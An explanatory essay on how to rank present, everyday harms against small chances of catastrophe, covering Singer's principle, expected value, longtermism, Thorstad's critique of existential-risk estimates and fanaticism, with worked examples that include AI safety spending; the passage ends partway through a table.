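# Ranking everyday harms against catastrophic risk

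## The principle of preventing the worst harms, and the choice it leaves open

Ranking harms means deciding which to prevent first when there isn't enough time and money to prevent them all. This is hardest when the harms differ in kind as well as size, as when one is already affecting many people, most of whom will survive it, and another would kill millions but will probably never happen. Governments face this choice in public health when they divide money between vaccinating people now and stockpiling supplies for a possible future epidemic. With artificial intelligence (AI), the question is whether to treat the harms AI systems already cause as urgently as the chance that AI will one day cause a catastrophe.

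A harm, here, is anything that leaves a person worse off than they would otherwise have been, whether somebody caused it or it simply happened. Causing a harm may be morally worse than failing to prevent one, but people need protection from both. An everyday harm is one that is already happening or nearly certain, usually spread over many people and usually not fatal, such as a wrongly refused benefit or a bout of illness. A catastrophic risk is a chance of an event that would kill or ruin very many people at once, with human extinction as the extreme case. Because a catastrophic risk is a chance of harm rather than a harm itself, comparing it with an everyday harm requires first deciding how much weight to give a chance of harm.

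### When we ought to help

The philosopher Peter Singer (1972), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, wrote about a case in which the harm was neither rare nor in doubt. Poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had made destitute refugees of at least nine million people from East Bengal. Keeping them alive for a year would cost an estimated £464 million, and all the donors together had given about £65 million. To work out what this asked of people in rich countries, he put forward a principle in two strengths:

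- The strong version: if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do so.
- The moderate version: if we can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything morally significant at all, we ought to do so.

His example is a person who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning in it. Wading in will muddy the walker's clothes, but that is a trivial loss and the child's death would be very bad, so on either version the walker ought to wade in.

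Neither version gives any weight to distance, or to the presence of other people who could help just as easily. Singer imagines a donor who reasons that he owes only £5, because the refugees would have enough if everyone in his position gave that much. This reasoning would be sound if everyone did give £5, but they do not, so giving more would still prevent suffering. How much he ought to give depends on what his gift adds to what other people are actually giving.

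The two versions differ on how much a person must give. The strong version seems to require people to keep giving until one more pound would cause them or their families as much suffering as it relieved. The moderate version may allow them to stop earlier, since reducing one's family to near destitution is arguably a significant evil. Singer thinks the strong version is correct. He offered the moderate one only to show that even a principle nobody could reasonably reject would disrupt ordinary life in rich countries. In a later postscript, he conceded that the moderate version allows people to avoid giving too easily, because someone could sincerely believe that dressing fashionably matters morally.

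The principle gives much less guidance on whom to help first than on whether to help, because it was built to compare a harm with what the helper would sacrifice to prevent it. Suppose a child is drowning in each of two ponds, and a walker can reach only one in time. Singer's notion of sacrifice includes failing to promote a good comparable to the harm prevented, so saving either child involves a comparable sacrifice, namely the other child. The principle still implies that walking on is wrong, since the walker could save one child at the expense of only a muddy coat, but it does not determine which child to save.

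The principle does give an answer when the two harms are plainly unequal: nobody may leave a child to drown in order to rescue somebody's hat. But its other answers depend on what "comparable" means, and Singer deliberately left that open, so anyone using the principle has to supply their own ranking of harms. He wrote in the postscript that saying what counts as morally significant would take a complete ethical theory, and that he wanted an argument that would move readers who did not share his leaning towards utilitarianism (roughly, the view that we should bring about the greatest total well-being).

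In places Singer went further, writing that we ought to be preventing "as much suffering as we can". He added in the postscript that aid should be of whatever type is most effective, which he thought favoured agricultural development over emergency food in most cases. Giving What We Can, in *Famine, Affluence and Morality, by Peter Singer*, credits the essay with inspiring the modern effective giving movement, understandably, since these remarks imply a duty to help where it does the most good.

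Singer even addressed an early form of the conflict between present and future harm. Critics said that feeding the refugees merely postponed starvation, because population growth would bring the famine back. He noted that this objection set a belief about the future against present suffering, but he thought the evidence for the belief was very good. He concluded that anyone who accepted it should put the money into population control, as the better way to prevent famine. So he allowed a later harm to outrank a present one, given good evidence, but he did not have to consider a disaster that would probably never happen.

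### What "most significant" could mean

The obvious way to fill the gap is to add a ranking to the principle, so that we ought to prevent the most significant harms within our reach. Most people would accept this version, partly because it can be read in at least four ways.

The "worst harm" could mean the harm that is worst for any one person or the harm that is largest in total. In a case from Parfit (2017), doctors can either give one person twenty more years of life or give a thousand other people five more years each. The single patient stands to lose four times as much as any of the others, but together the others stand to lose 5,000 years, which is 250 times as much as the single patient. Doctors trying to prevent the worst harm would therefore treat the single patient under the first meaning and the thousand under the second.

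Even the worst harm "for one person" is somewhat ambiguous. Scanlon (1996), in *The Status of Well-Being*, mentions that a duty to help might give preference to the people whose lives we can improve the most and to the people whose lives are going worst. These need not be the same people. Someone in good health who is about to lose a leg has more to lose than someone who has been bedridden for years and is about to catch a cold, but the second person is worse off before and after.

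"Most significant" could also mean largest in expectation. The expected harm of an event is the size of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over the outcomes:

expected harm = (p₁ × h₁) + (p₂ × h₂) + …

where each p is the probability of an outcome and each h is the harm in it. If an earthquake has one chance in a thousand of killing 50,000 people, and otherwise kills nobody, its expected harm is 50 deaths. This is a weighted average and not a forecast, since the earthquake will kill 50,000 people or none and there is no outcome in which it kills 50. On this reading the earthquake counts as a more significant harm than a certain accident that will kill 40. On a reading that went by the largest possible total it would count as more than a thousand times worse, and a person who attended only to what was bound to happen would leave it out altogether.

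Finally, the phrase could mean the harm that this agent can do most to prevent, as the words "within our reach" suggest. Suppose one disease kills 10,000 people a year and a further million pounds spent on it would save five of them, while another kills 500 and the same million would save fifty. The first disease is the larger problem, but the extra money would save more lives if spent on the second. The ranking also depends on the agent, so a surgeon and a legislator may rightly choose different priorities from the same list of harms.

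The readings can be combined, and someone might rank harms by the expected total that their own effort would remove. But any ranking by totals needs a common scale, and it is not clear that morality supplies one. Scanlon doubts that a general theory will ever tell us how much weight to give the different things that make a life go well. He also thinks, though he allows that he may be wrong, that our duties to strangers are mostly specific ones, such as relieving pain and distress, and do not derive from a general duty to promote well-being. If he is right, a figure for how many illnesses equal one death is itself a moral judgement, and anyone who uses one has to defend it.

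### Three senses of urgency

People who argue about which harms come first tend to argue about which are urgent, and the word has several meanings.

One is urgency of need, or how badly a person needs help. T. M. Scanlon (1975), in *Preference and Urgency*, asked what standard we use to judge this. A subjective standard relies only on the preferences of the people affected, and any other standard is objective. His example, which Bruenig quotes in a blog post disputing its use against cash transfers, is a man who would go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. The man may care about the monument as much as about food, but strangers don't necessarily have as strong a reason to help him build it as to help him eat. Scanlon argued that purely subjective standards give strongly counterintuitive results in such cases and that in practice we seem to use objective ones, although he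 found the reasons for doing so inconclusive and possibly circular.

Porter (2024), in *Enacted Appreciation and the Meta-Normative Structure of Urgency*, notes that urgency of need does not take time into account, and points to the more familiar idea of a closing window. A nurse has the same reason to restart a patient's circulation in the first minute as in the third, namely that the brain needs oxygen, but the reason grows more urgent as the minutes pass. Porter denies that urgency is just nearness to a deadline, because a narrowing opportunity is not in itself a reason to do anything, as high-pressure sales tactics show. The second sense of urgency, urgency of timing, is therefore better described as how much is lost by delay. A deadline raises it only if something of value is lost when the deadline passes.

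A person can need help badly without needing it soon. A patient with a fatal disease that a drug will cure equally well this month or next has a very great need, but a month's delay does him little harm. Many philosophers hold that moral reasons do not weaken across time, any more than they weaken across space. Moller (2006) argues in *Should we let people starve* that if we add a few fairly weak assumptions to this view, it becomes hard to deny that we should let people starve for now and delay the aid. Even if he is right, the starving people need food just as badly, because his argument is only about when to give aid.

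The third sense, urgency of priority, is how strong the reason is to act on a matter first. On Porter's own account, urgent considerations close off further deliberation about less urgent ones. He describes a doctor whose patient is losing nerve function day by day. A drug would probably stop the damage, but it takes four to ten days to work, and testing whether it is the right drug would take another day. A doctor who insists on certainty may prescribe correctly and still go wrong by committing too late. If an urgent matter closes off deliberation only about less urgent ones, an agent who faces two equally urgent matters still has to think about how to divide the effort between them.

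A claim that an everyday harm and a catastrophic risk are equally urgent could be about need, timing or priority. If it is about need, it compares one victim with another and ignores how many there are on each side. It is hard to believe when one victim faces death and the other the loss of a week's pay. If it is about timing, it means that a year's delay would do as much harm in one case as in the other, which could be true of harms of very different sizes. Priority is the sense that matters to a person with a budget to divide, because only a claim about priority implies what to do next. Need and the harm done by delay are then reasons for giving priority, along with size, probability and marginal effect. Equal priority would mean that the next pound or hour does as much good, or answers as strong a demand, on either side. That could be true at one level of spending and false at another,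 and it doesn't require equal budgets.

### The two programmes

In this invented example, a public body can pay for one of two programmes that cost the same. The body is not to blame for the harm that either would prevent.

- Programme A will certainly prevent 20 deaths and 100,000 lesser harms this year.
- Programme B will lower the chance of a catastrophe that would kill 800 million people from 1% to 0.99999%.

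To add up the harms, we assume that a lesser harm is a thousandth as bad as a death. If a death takes away forty years of life, a lesser harm is about as bad as losing two weeks. The 100,000 lesser harms then count as 100 deaths, and Programme A prevents the equivalent of 120 deaths in total. This exchange rate is stipulated, and Scanlon gives us reason to be wary of such stipulations. Philosophers also dispute whether we may add up harms to different people in this way at all. *Lives, Limbs, and Liver Spots* (Liao and Lim 2024) discusses the view that the largest sum of claims should prevail only sometimes, depending on how strong the claims are.

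Programme B cuts the risk by one chance in ten million. Multiplied by 800 million lives, that prevents 80 deaths in expectation. The whole risk amounts to eight million deaths in expectation, so the programme removes one part in a hundred thousand of it. This reduction is the marginal effect that the money buys. For now, we assume the two percentages are known, though in real cases they seldom are.

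At the end of the year, the body could count what Programme A had done, but not what Programme B had done. The catastrophe had a 99% chance of not happening even without the programme, so if it didn't happen, nobody could tell whether Programme B had prevented it.

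## Ranking by the expected harm that effort prevents

The public body cannot rank its two programmes until it decides what a small reduction in risk is worth. A common answer in public policy is to multiply each harm by its probability and fund whichever programme prevents the most expected harm for its cost.

### Why multiply by probability

One reason to calculate expected harm is that people judge size badly without numbers. *How to choose which world problem to focus on*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a study in which people would pay about as much to save 2,000 birds from oil spills as to save 200,000. Someone who compared a 1% risk with a 0.01% risk by feel could easily be wrong by a similar factor.

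The simplest argument for multiplying by probability applies to anyone who makes many similar choices. Suppose a health service faces 1,000 separate choices, each between certainly saving one patient and taking a one-in-ten chance of saving twenty. Always taking the certain option would save 1,000 patients, while always taking the chance would save about 2,000, and very rarely fewer than 1,400.

This argument gives little support to Programme B, which lowers the chance of a catastrophe by one in ten million. A funder would have to support about ten million programmes like it before it could expect one to prevent a catastrophe, and nobody will ever fund that many.

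A better argument for Programme B is that small cuts in risk add up. Suppose 100,000 towns could each pay for one programme of this size, and together the programmes would remove the whole 1% risk. If every town dismissed its own contribution as negligible, 800 million people would still face a 1% chance of death that the towns could have spared them. Removing the risk prevents eight million deaths in expectation, so each town's equal share is 80. The argument assumes that equal cuts in the risk are worth the same, and some philosophers think that a very small chance of making a difference should count for less than its expected value, or for nothing.

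### What the money adds

Programme B ranks first by 80 to 20 if we count only deaths, but Programme A ranks first by 120 to 80 once we include the lesser harms. This second ranking depends on the exchange rate between lesser harms and deaths. A stays ahead as long as a lesser harm is worth more than about 1/1,700 of a death, which is roughly nine days of life if a death takes away forty years. The ranking also depends on how much B reduces the risk, since B would tie with A if it cut the risk by 1.5 chances in ten million instead of one.

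The body has to compare Programme A with the small part of the catastrophic risk that Programme B removes, because it cannot remove the whole risk. A person who ranked the two problems by size would put the catastrophe first without doing any of this arithmetic.

### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

Agents seldom know the marginal effect of their money as exactly as the public body does. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* offers a way to estimate it from scale, neglectedness and solvability (also called tractability), together with how well a particular person suits the work. *Against neglectedness*, an essay criticising the framework, sets out the main factors as fractions:

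- Scale is the good done divided by the percentage of the problem solved.
- Solvability is the percentage of the problem solved divided by the percentage increase in resources.
- Neglectedness is the percentage increase in resources that one extra person or pound represents.

Suppose a disease kills 10,000 people a year, donors spend £50 million a year on it, and doubling that sum would prevent a tenth of the deaths. One percent of the problem is then 100 deaths. A 1% rise in spending solves about 0.1% of the problem, and an extra £1 million is a 2% rise. The extra million would therefore prevent 100 × 0.1 × 2 = 20 deaths.

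When we multiply the three factors, the percentages cancel and leave the good done per extra pound, which is the marginal effect. So an agent who already knows the marginal effect doesn't need the formula. If the public body worked out that Programme B prevents 80 deaths and then ranked it higher for being neglected, it would count neglectedness twice.

*Against neglectedness* objects that the framework puts too much weight on neglectedness. The objection has some force, because low spending makes extra money more useful only if returns diminish. The usual assumption is that they do so logarithmically, meaning that each doubling of resources solves the same further share of the problem. If S is the size of the problem, R the resources already going to it and k a measure of tractability, then:

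harm prevented by the next unit of resources = S × k / R

If one problem is a tenth as large as another, equally tractable, and receives a fiftieth of the resources, the next unit of resources does five times as much good on the smaller problem. Dividing S by ten cuts the return to a tenth, but dividing R by fifty multiplies it by fifty. The returns become equal once spending on the smaller problem has grown fivefold, when it receives a tenth of the larger problem's resources, in proportion to its size. The next pound can therefore do the most good on a smaller harm even if that harm doesn't warrant an equal budget.

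The result depends on the two problems being equally tractable, and tractability varies widely. According to *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*, doubling the resources spent on a problem might reduce the damage by 10–100% where progress is easy and by only 1% where it is slow. If doubling solved 10% of the large problem and 1% of the small one, extra effort on the small problem would prevent half as much harm as effort on the large one, instead of five times as much. Neglect and tractability may also be connected, since people sometimes neglect a problem because they have tried to solve it and found nothing that works. Evidence that few people work on a harm therefore needs to come with some evidence that more people would help.

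The formula also fails when nothing happens below a minimum effort. Suppose a regulator will not license a vaccine without a trial that costs £20 million. If one donor gives £1 million and nobody else contributes, the gift prevents nothing, however neglected the disease is. The donor should either compare what the full £20 million would achieve here and elsewhere, or estimate how likely the gift is to complete the trial's budget. The logarithmic formula is most misleading in this case, because it implies that the return on the next pound grows without limit as existing spending approaches zero.

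### Counting future generations

Programme B's 80 deaths include only people who would be alive when the catastrophe struck. A catastrophe that ended the human species would also prevent all future generations from existing. Counting those people can make the expected harm of extinction enormously larger.

Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, trace part of the argument to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued in 2003 that total utilitarianism implies that we should maximise the chance that humanity eventually settles space. Greaves and MacAskill defend a broader view, strong longtermism, which holds that the most important feature of our actions is their effect on the far future.

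Their argument depends on an estimate of how many people there will be. In the most cautious case they consider, ten billion people live in each century for a million years, roughly as long as a typical mammal species survives. That makes 10¹⁴ (100 trillion) future lives. They also use a low estimate of 10¹⁸ and a main estimate of 10²⁴, which include small probabilities of far more lives. A one-in-a-billion chance that humanity fills the solar system, with 10²⁷ lives, would be enough to give an expected 10¹⁸.

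An average like this is hard to lower. A 50% chance that there will be no future people only halves it, while a 1% chance of a trillion people a century for 100 million years would multiply the cautious estimate by a hundred.

Suppose the catastrophe that kills 800 million people has a one in a thousand chance of leading to human extinction. Programme B then lowers the probability of extinction by one in ten billion. With 10¹⁴ future lives at stake, that reduction is worth 10,000 lives in expectation, in addition to the original 80. Programme A still prevents the equivalent of 120 deaths, and it would match Programme B only if each lesser harm were about a tenth as bad as dying.

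Greaves and MacAskill base the comparison on real spending. They treat malaria bed nets as the best way to help people now, at about $4,000 per life saved in 2020, or 0.025 lives per $100. They then estimate how many future lives $100 would add, in expectation, if spent on preventing extinction or an equally bad outcome.

| What the $100 pays for | 10²⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ future lives | 10¹⁴ future lives |
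|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Making advanced AI safer | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

On the main and low estimates, asteroid detection, pandemic preparation and the AI work all beat bed nets. On the cautious estimate, only the AI work does, though pandemic preparation falls just short and asteroid detection falls far short. But the figure for AI has the weakest support. Greaves and MacAskill say there is no hard quantitative evidence for it. They rely on their own judgement that the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is at least 0.1% and that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would remove 1% of that risk. They also call neglectedness crucial to their argument, and are unsure the argument would hold if a tenth of the world's income already went to the best work of this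 kind.

Some people do not think the absence of future lives is a loss. On a person-affecting view, we should make people's lives good but have no reason to create more good lives. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper points out that extinction would not be so bad on this view. The institute adds that the view is still compatible with longtermism, because people can also try to improve the lives of whoever will exist in the far future.

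### Thorstad's model of constant risk

In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad criticises this multiplication while accepting, for the sake of argument, that future lives count fully and that we should maximise expected value. He targets a pair of beliefs that often go together, namely that extinction is quite likely this century and that preventing it is therefore astronomically valuable. Toby Ord, for instance, has put the chance of an existential catastrophe (extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential) by 2100 at one in six. Thorstad argues that the more dangerous the world is, the less there may be to gain from making it slightly safer.

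His simple model, which he takes from Ord, makes three assumptions:

- Every century of human existence has the same value, v.
- Every century carries the same risk of extinction, r.
- Nothing of value happens after extinction.

Humanity survives this century with probability 1 − r, survives this century and the next with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore:

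v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

If the risk is 20% a century, the whole future is worth only four centuries like this one. At 0.1% it is worth 999.

Now suppose somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks alone. The risk falls from r to (1 − f)r, so the chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. If humanity does survive, it gets this century's value, v, and then still has the expected future of v(1 − r)/r, which add up to v/r. Multiplying the extra chance of survival by what survival is worth gives:

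f × r × v/r = f × v

Because r cancels, cutting the risk by a tenth is worth the same whether the risk is 20% or 2%. At 20%, the cut raises the chance of survival by two percentage points, and survival is worth five centuries, so the gain is a tenth of a century. At 2%, the cut raises the chance of survival by only 0.2 points, but survival is worth fifty centuries, so the gain is the same. A higher risk leaves more risk to remove but makes survival worth less, and the two effects offset each other exactly.

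Removing all of this century's risk would therefore be worth at most v, the value of one extra century. That is still a great deal, since a century contains billions of lives. But *High risk, low reward* points out that removing a trillionth of the risk would be worth a trillionth of a century, and that lifting several people out of poverty might be worth more.

The model can reverse the ranking of the two programmes. If extinction risk from all sources is 20% a century and each century has ten billion lives, survival is worth 50 billion lives instead of 100 trillion. Assuming the catastrophe still has one chance in a thousand of ending the species, Programme B's one-in-ten-billion improvement then preserves five future lives instead of 10,000. Adding the original 80 makes 85, so Programme A ranks first again with 120. If the total risk were 0.1% a century, the same improvement would preserve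 1,000 future lives and Programme B would rank first.

Thorstad tries several changes that might restore astronomical value. Measuring risk reduction in percentage points does not help, because removing one point is worth a tenth as much when the risk is 20% as when it is 2%. Assuming that each century is better than the last helps more. If value grows in proportion to the number of centuries that have passed, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth half a century at a risk of 20%, and fifty centuries at 0.2%. If value grows with the square of that number, the cut is worth 4.5 centuries and 49,950 centuries, respectively. Growth can therefore make risk reduction enormously valuable, but mostly for people who already think the risk is low.

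He also considers an action that lowers the risk in every future century. If the risk starts at 20% per century, permanently cutting it by a tenth is worth only five-ninths of a century, and even permanently cutting it by nine-tenths is worth 45 centuries.

### The time of perils

The most helpful change is to assume that the danger is temporary. Under the time of perils hypothesis, named after a phrase used by the astronomer Carl Sagan, the risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. If so, reducing this century's risk improves the odds of reaching a long and safe future.

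If the dangerous period lasts N centuries, and V is the value of the safe future that follows it, the gain from cutting this century's risk by f is:

fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + f × r × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × V

The left-hand term can never exceed v, so any astronomical value has to come from the right-hand term. *High risk, low reward* gives the following values for a 10% cut in risk when the risk during the dangerous period is 20% per century.

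| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk 1% a century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6v | 16v | 160v |
| 10 centuries | 0.4v | 2.8v | 26.9v |
| 50 centuries | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |

So the dangerous period has to be short and the later risk tiny. Thorstad compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of one weekend with someone who has that chance every day for a year. The first should put great effort into surviving the weekend. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

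Thorstad doubts that we have good reason to expect such a fall in risk. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but neither explains in much detail how wisdom would make extinction thousands of times less likely. Greater unity among nations, for example, would give governments more reason to protect everyone. But India and China each already contain over 15% of the world's people, so a single world government would have less than seven times as many people to protect as either has now.

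Leopold Aschenbrenner offers another argument, based on an economic model in which richer societies spend more on safety and drive the risk towards zero. Thorstad thinks this is among the best arguments available, but he objects that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas the people most worried about extinction blame new technology. He also objects that the model assumes societies will divide their resources well.

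Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the natural risk over the next century at only one in ten thousand. A hostile superintelligence or an engineered disease could probably reach a nearby colony too.

Thorstad leaves out the argument that advanced AI could end the dangerous period by managing the other risks. He says in a footnote that it raises too many questions to settle in one paper. This is a large omission, because many people who want to prevent an AI catastrophe hope that AI will do this.

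### Errors in published estimates

Thorstad's *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* examines other researchers' published estimates. A forum *Summary* of the paper describes three errors.

The first mistake is to confuse the risk over all of future history with the risk in one century. Cutting the total risk of extinction over the next billion years by even one in a hundred million requires a very low risk in each century. After the cut, humanity's chance of surviving that long must be at least one in a hundred million. A billion years contains ten million centuries, so the risk in each would have to be around one in a million. Someone who thinks the current risk is 15–20% a century would have to imagine it falling by a factor of about 100,000 and staying that low.

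Estimates also leave out background risk, the chance that something else will end the species. Greaves and MacAskill's figures for pandemics show how much this can matter. They suppose that spending $250 billion on healthcare systems would remove 1% of a one-in-22,000 risk of extinction. With 10¹⁴ future lives at stake, that preserves about 45 million lives at roughly $5,500 each, close to the cost of saving a life with bed nets. If other dangers keep the total risk at 20% a century, the expected number of future lives falls to 50 billion, and the same money preserves about 23,000 lives at $11 million each. Neither figure counts the ordinary illness that better healthcare would prevent, which might justify the spending by itself.

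The remaining error is in estimates of future lives, which often multiply the number of people a planet could support by how long people could live there. But birth rates have fallen as countries have grown richer, and most demographers expect the world's population to start shrinking by about 2100. The philosopher William MacAskill has imagined a future of five million groups of ten billion people. The demographers Geruso and Spears project no more than three such groups, even assuming their most optimistic birth rate and no extinction.

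The *Summary* includes a test by Christian Tarsney, another philosopher, that assumes much more growth. If humanity expands through space at a tenth of the speed of light and fills every planet it reaches, preventing extinction does more good than a near-term programme as long as the risk stays below about 1.34% a century. If settlers spend 1,000 years on each planet before moving on, the limit falls to about 0.145%. Both limits are well below the 15–20% risk that many longtermists believe in.

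### Replies to Thorstad

The most important reply is that Thorstad has to do more than show that the time of perils is unproven. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* argues that even a little credence in humanity reaching a state of almost no risk is enough to keep the expected value of preventing extinction very high. Suppose there is a 10% chance that such a state is possible, and a 10% chance that nothing else kills us before we reach it. The expected value of preventing extinction then falls by a factor of 100, which hardly matters if the original figure was many billions of times larger than for any alternative.

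Thorstad's own formula supports this reply. Suppose somebody is 99% sure that the risk will stay at 20% a century forever, but thinks there is a 1% chance that it will fall to one in a million after two centuries. If it does fall, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth about 16,000 centuries. A 1% chance of that is worth 160 centuries, compared with a tenth of a century if the risk is sure to stay constant. The value therefore stays low only if the time of perils is extremely unlikely. Thorstad's objections to the arguments for it may justify doubt, but it is much less clear that they justify being so confident that it is false.

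Another reply, *Extinction risk and longtermism*, quotes Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to assign a very high or very low probability to humanity lasting a billion years. It also suggests that a constant risk might be well below 0.1% a year, which would make any particular extinction risk more important to address.

Critics of the population argument reason in the same way. In *Is there actually a standard or convincing response to David*, a 2025 forum discussion, one commenter notes that some people hope to create vast populations of digital minds, whose size would not depend on human birth rates. The commenter also expects birth rates to recover eventually as groups that have more children become a larger share of the population. According to the *Summary*, Thorstad answers that birth rates are falling in those groups too and that children do not reliably adopt their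 parents' views about family size.

Thorstad has a more general answer to such replies, which the *discussion* quotes from an interview. Longtermists tell him that even if he is right about population, their estimate can lose some zeros and still come out ahead. They then say the same about the time of perils. Each reply may work by itself, but if one argument removes eight zeros and the other removes nine, an estimate that began fifteen zeros ahead of its rivals loses seventeen and falls behind.

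His calculation is right only if the doubts are independent, and they may not be. A future with very capable, well-controlled AI might be both unusually safe and unusually populous, so subtracting the zeros separately would overstate the loss. Dependence could also count against longtermists. If the worlds where extra effort now most improves the chance of survival are also the worlds that stay dangerous afterwards, multiplying an average effect by an average future overstates the gain. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* extends the model to risks that vary over time and effects that last for different periods, which allows some of these assumptions to be tested.

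The economist Philip Trammell was more critical in the *discussion*, writing that other people had refuted every important argument of Thorstad's before he made it. Trammell was mainly referring to a different paper, in which Thorstad claims that the far future matters most in only a few kinds of decision. Trammell replied that any donor can give to asteroid monitoring, and that Greaves and MacAskill have shown that this does more than twice as much good as the best charity that helps people now. By their figures, however, that is true only if there are far more than 10¹⁴ lives to come. Another commenter objected that protection from asteroids is worth much less if AI may soon end the species. This is Thorstad's point about background risk, and Trammell agreed that it was a reasonable way to challenge the calculation.

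Even if Trammell is right about asteroids, it would not follow that longtermists are right about AI, where it is much harder to know which efforts help. Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, acknowledge that the standard arguments establish only a minimal longtermism, not more ambitious versions, and they do not reach a firm view on which is more plausible. A commenter on *Contra Thorstad* adds that the case for preventing extinction originally required only a dangerous technology and a large future, but now also requires a technology that can remove nearly all other risks if people use it well. Somebody who doubts that superintelligence is possible has little reason to grant that premise.

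Tarsney concludes, in a passage the *discussion* also quotes, that the case for longtermism seems robust for people who maximise expected value and are willing to rely on tiny probabilities of astronomical payoffs. If they are unwilling to rely on such probabilities, he thinks the case may depend on factual claims that are plausible but not obvious.

None of this matters if preventing a catastrophe is worth the money just for people already alive, and *High risk, low reward* allows that some efforts may be. Greaves and MacAskill's deliberately cautious figures for AI imply that $1 billion would remove 1% of a 0.1% risk, lowering the chance of catastrophe by one in 100,000. With eight billion people alive, that prevents 80,000 deaths in expectation, at $12,500 each, about three times the cost of saving a life with bed nets. But the surveys they cite give a typical estimate of 5% for the risk.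 If the same money still removed 1% of it, each death prevented would cost $250, and the AI work would come first even without counting future generations.

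## Very small chances of very great harm

By Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figures, spending $12,500 on making AI safer saves one life in expectation. That expected life is about one chance in eight billion of saving everybody alive. Spending the same amount on bed nets would almost certainly save about three people. Many donors would choose the bed nets even if the AI work saved far more lives in expectation, because the AI donation will almost certainly make no difference. Philosophers disagree about whether that is a good reason.

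### Fanaticism and Pascal's mugging

In *Tiny probabilities of great value*, the philosopher Petra Kosonen compares a series of charities. Charity A is certain to save one person. Charity B has a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people, and Charity C has a 0.1% chance of saving 10,000. The series ends with Charity Z, which has one chance in 10²⁶ of saving 10²⁷ people. Every charity after A saves ten people in expectation, so anyone who ranks them by expected lives saved must prefer all of them to A. Preferring B seems reasonable, but a donor who chooses Z over A lets one person die and almost certainly saves nobody.

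Wilkinson (2020), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, defines the view that leads to Z:

- Fanaticism: for any probability above zero, and any finite amount of value v, there is a finite amount V so large that a chance of V at that probability, and otherwise nothing, is better than v for certain.

Ranking by expected value leads to fanaticism whenever there is no limit to how valuable an outcome can be, because a small chance of V beats a certain v once V exceeds v divided by the probability. For example, a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving more than 120 trillion lives beats saving 120 lives for certain. Fanaticism does not imply that any real charity offers stakes that large, so somebody could accept it and still give to Charity A.

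The best-known illustration is Pascal's mugging, which Nick Bostrom published in 2009. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) discusses a version in which a stranger asks you for a small amount of money and promises to use magic to give you a thousand quadrillion (10¹⁸) happy days in the Seventh Dimension in return. If you think there is one chance in a trillion that he is telling the truth, his offer is worth a million happy days in expectation, or about 2,700 years. If you think the chance is smaller, he can make up for it by promising more days.

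Trusting him less as his promises grow only helps if your confidence falls at least as fast as the promises rise, so that a promise a thousand times larger is at most a thousandth as likely to be true. Some loss of confidence is reasonable, but nothing guarantees that it will always fall that fast.

Programme B is much less extreme than the mugger's offer. But it changes the chance of catastrophe by only one in ten million, and a rule strict enough to exclude the mugger's offer might exclude Programme B too.

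### The continuum argument

The simplest argument for fanaticism starts from choices that hardly anyone would call fanatical. *Tiny probabilities of great value* takes an example from Beckstead and Thomas. You have one year left to live, and the devil offers to trade it for ten happy years with probability 0.999, but otherwise you die at once. You accept, and he then offers a hundred years with probability 0.999². Each new offer multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

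| Trades accepted | Chance of getting the years | Years of happy life |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 |
| 1 | 99.9% | 10 |
| 10 | 99% | 10 billion |
| 693 | 50% | 10⁶⁹³ |
| 4,603 | 1% | 10⁴⁶⁰³ |
| 50,000 | less than 1 in 10²¹ | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ |

Each trade looks good, but someone who accepts them all gives up a guaranteed year of life and almost certainly dies immediately. The argument needs two principles to reach this result. One is that a large enough increase in the prize can make up for any slight fall in its probability. The other is transitivity, which means if one option is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then the first is better than the third.

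In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2021) conclude that every theory of risky choice must be reckless, timid or non-transitive. A reckless theory implies we should take all the trades. A timid one allows us to turn down an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. A person who stops trading when the chance reaches 1%, for example, must refuse a 0.999% chance of any longer life, even one a billion times as long. A non-transitive theory allows someone to prefer each gamble to the one before it and still prefer the original year to the last gamble. The devil could then charge a small fee for every swap, including the swap back to the original year, and start again.

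### Wilkinson's defence

Wilkinson accepts recklessness. He admits that fanaticism is counterintuitive, but doubts that our intuitions about small probabilities are reliable. In the studies he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a one-in-100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a one-in-a-million chance. Some people would not pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. This evidence should worry anyone who dismisses a 1% risk by intuition, though it does not show that donating to Charity Z is wise.

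His other arguments are about what people have to accept if they reject fanaticism. One consequence is that their ranking may depend on remote events that nobody can affect, such as what happened in ancient Egypt. *In Defence of Moderation* (Barrett 2024) sets out a small version of the problem, in which the numbers are lives and each column is a possible case with a 20% chance. The distant planet stands for anything outside our control.

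| | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe option | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Long shot | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Distant planet | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
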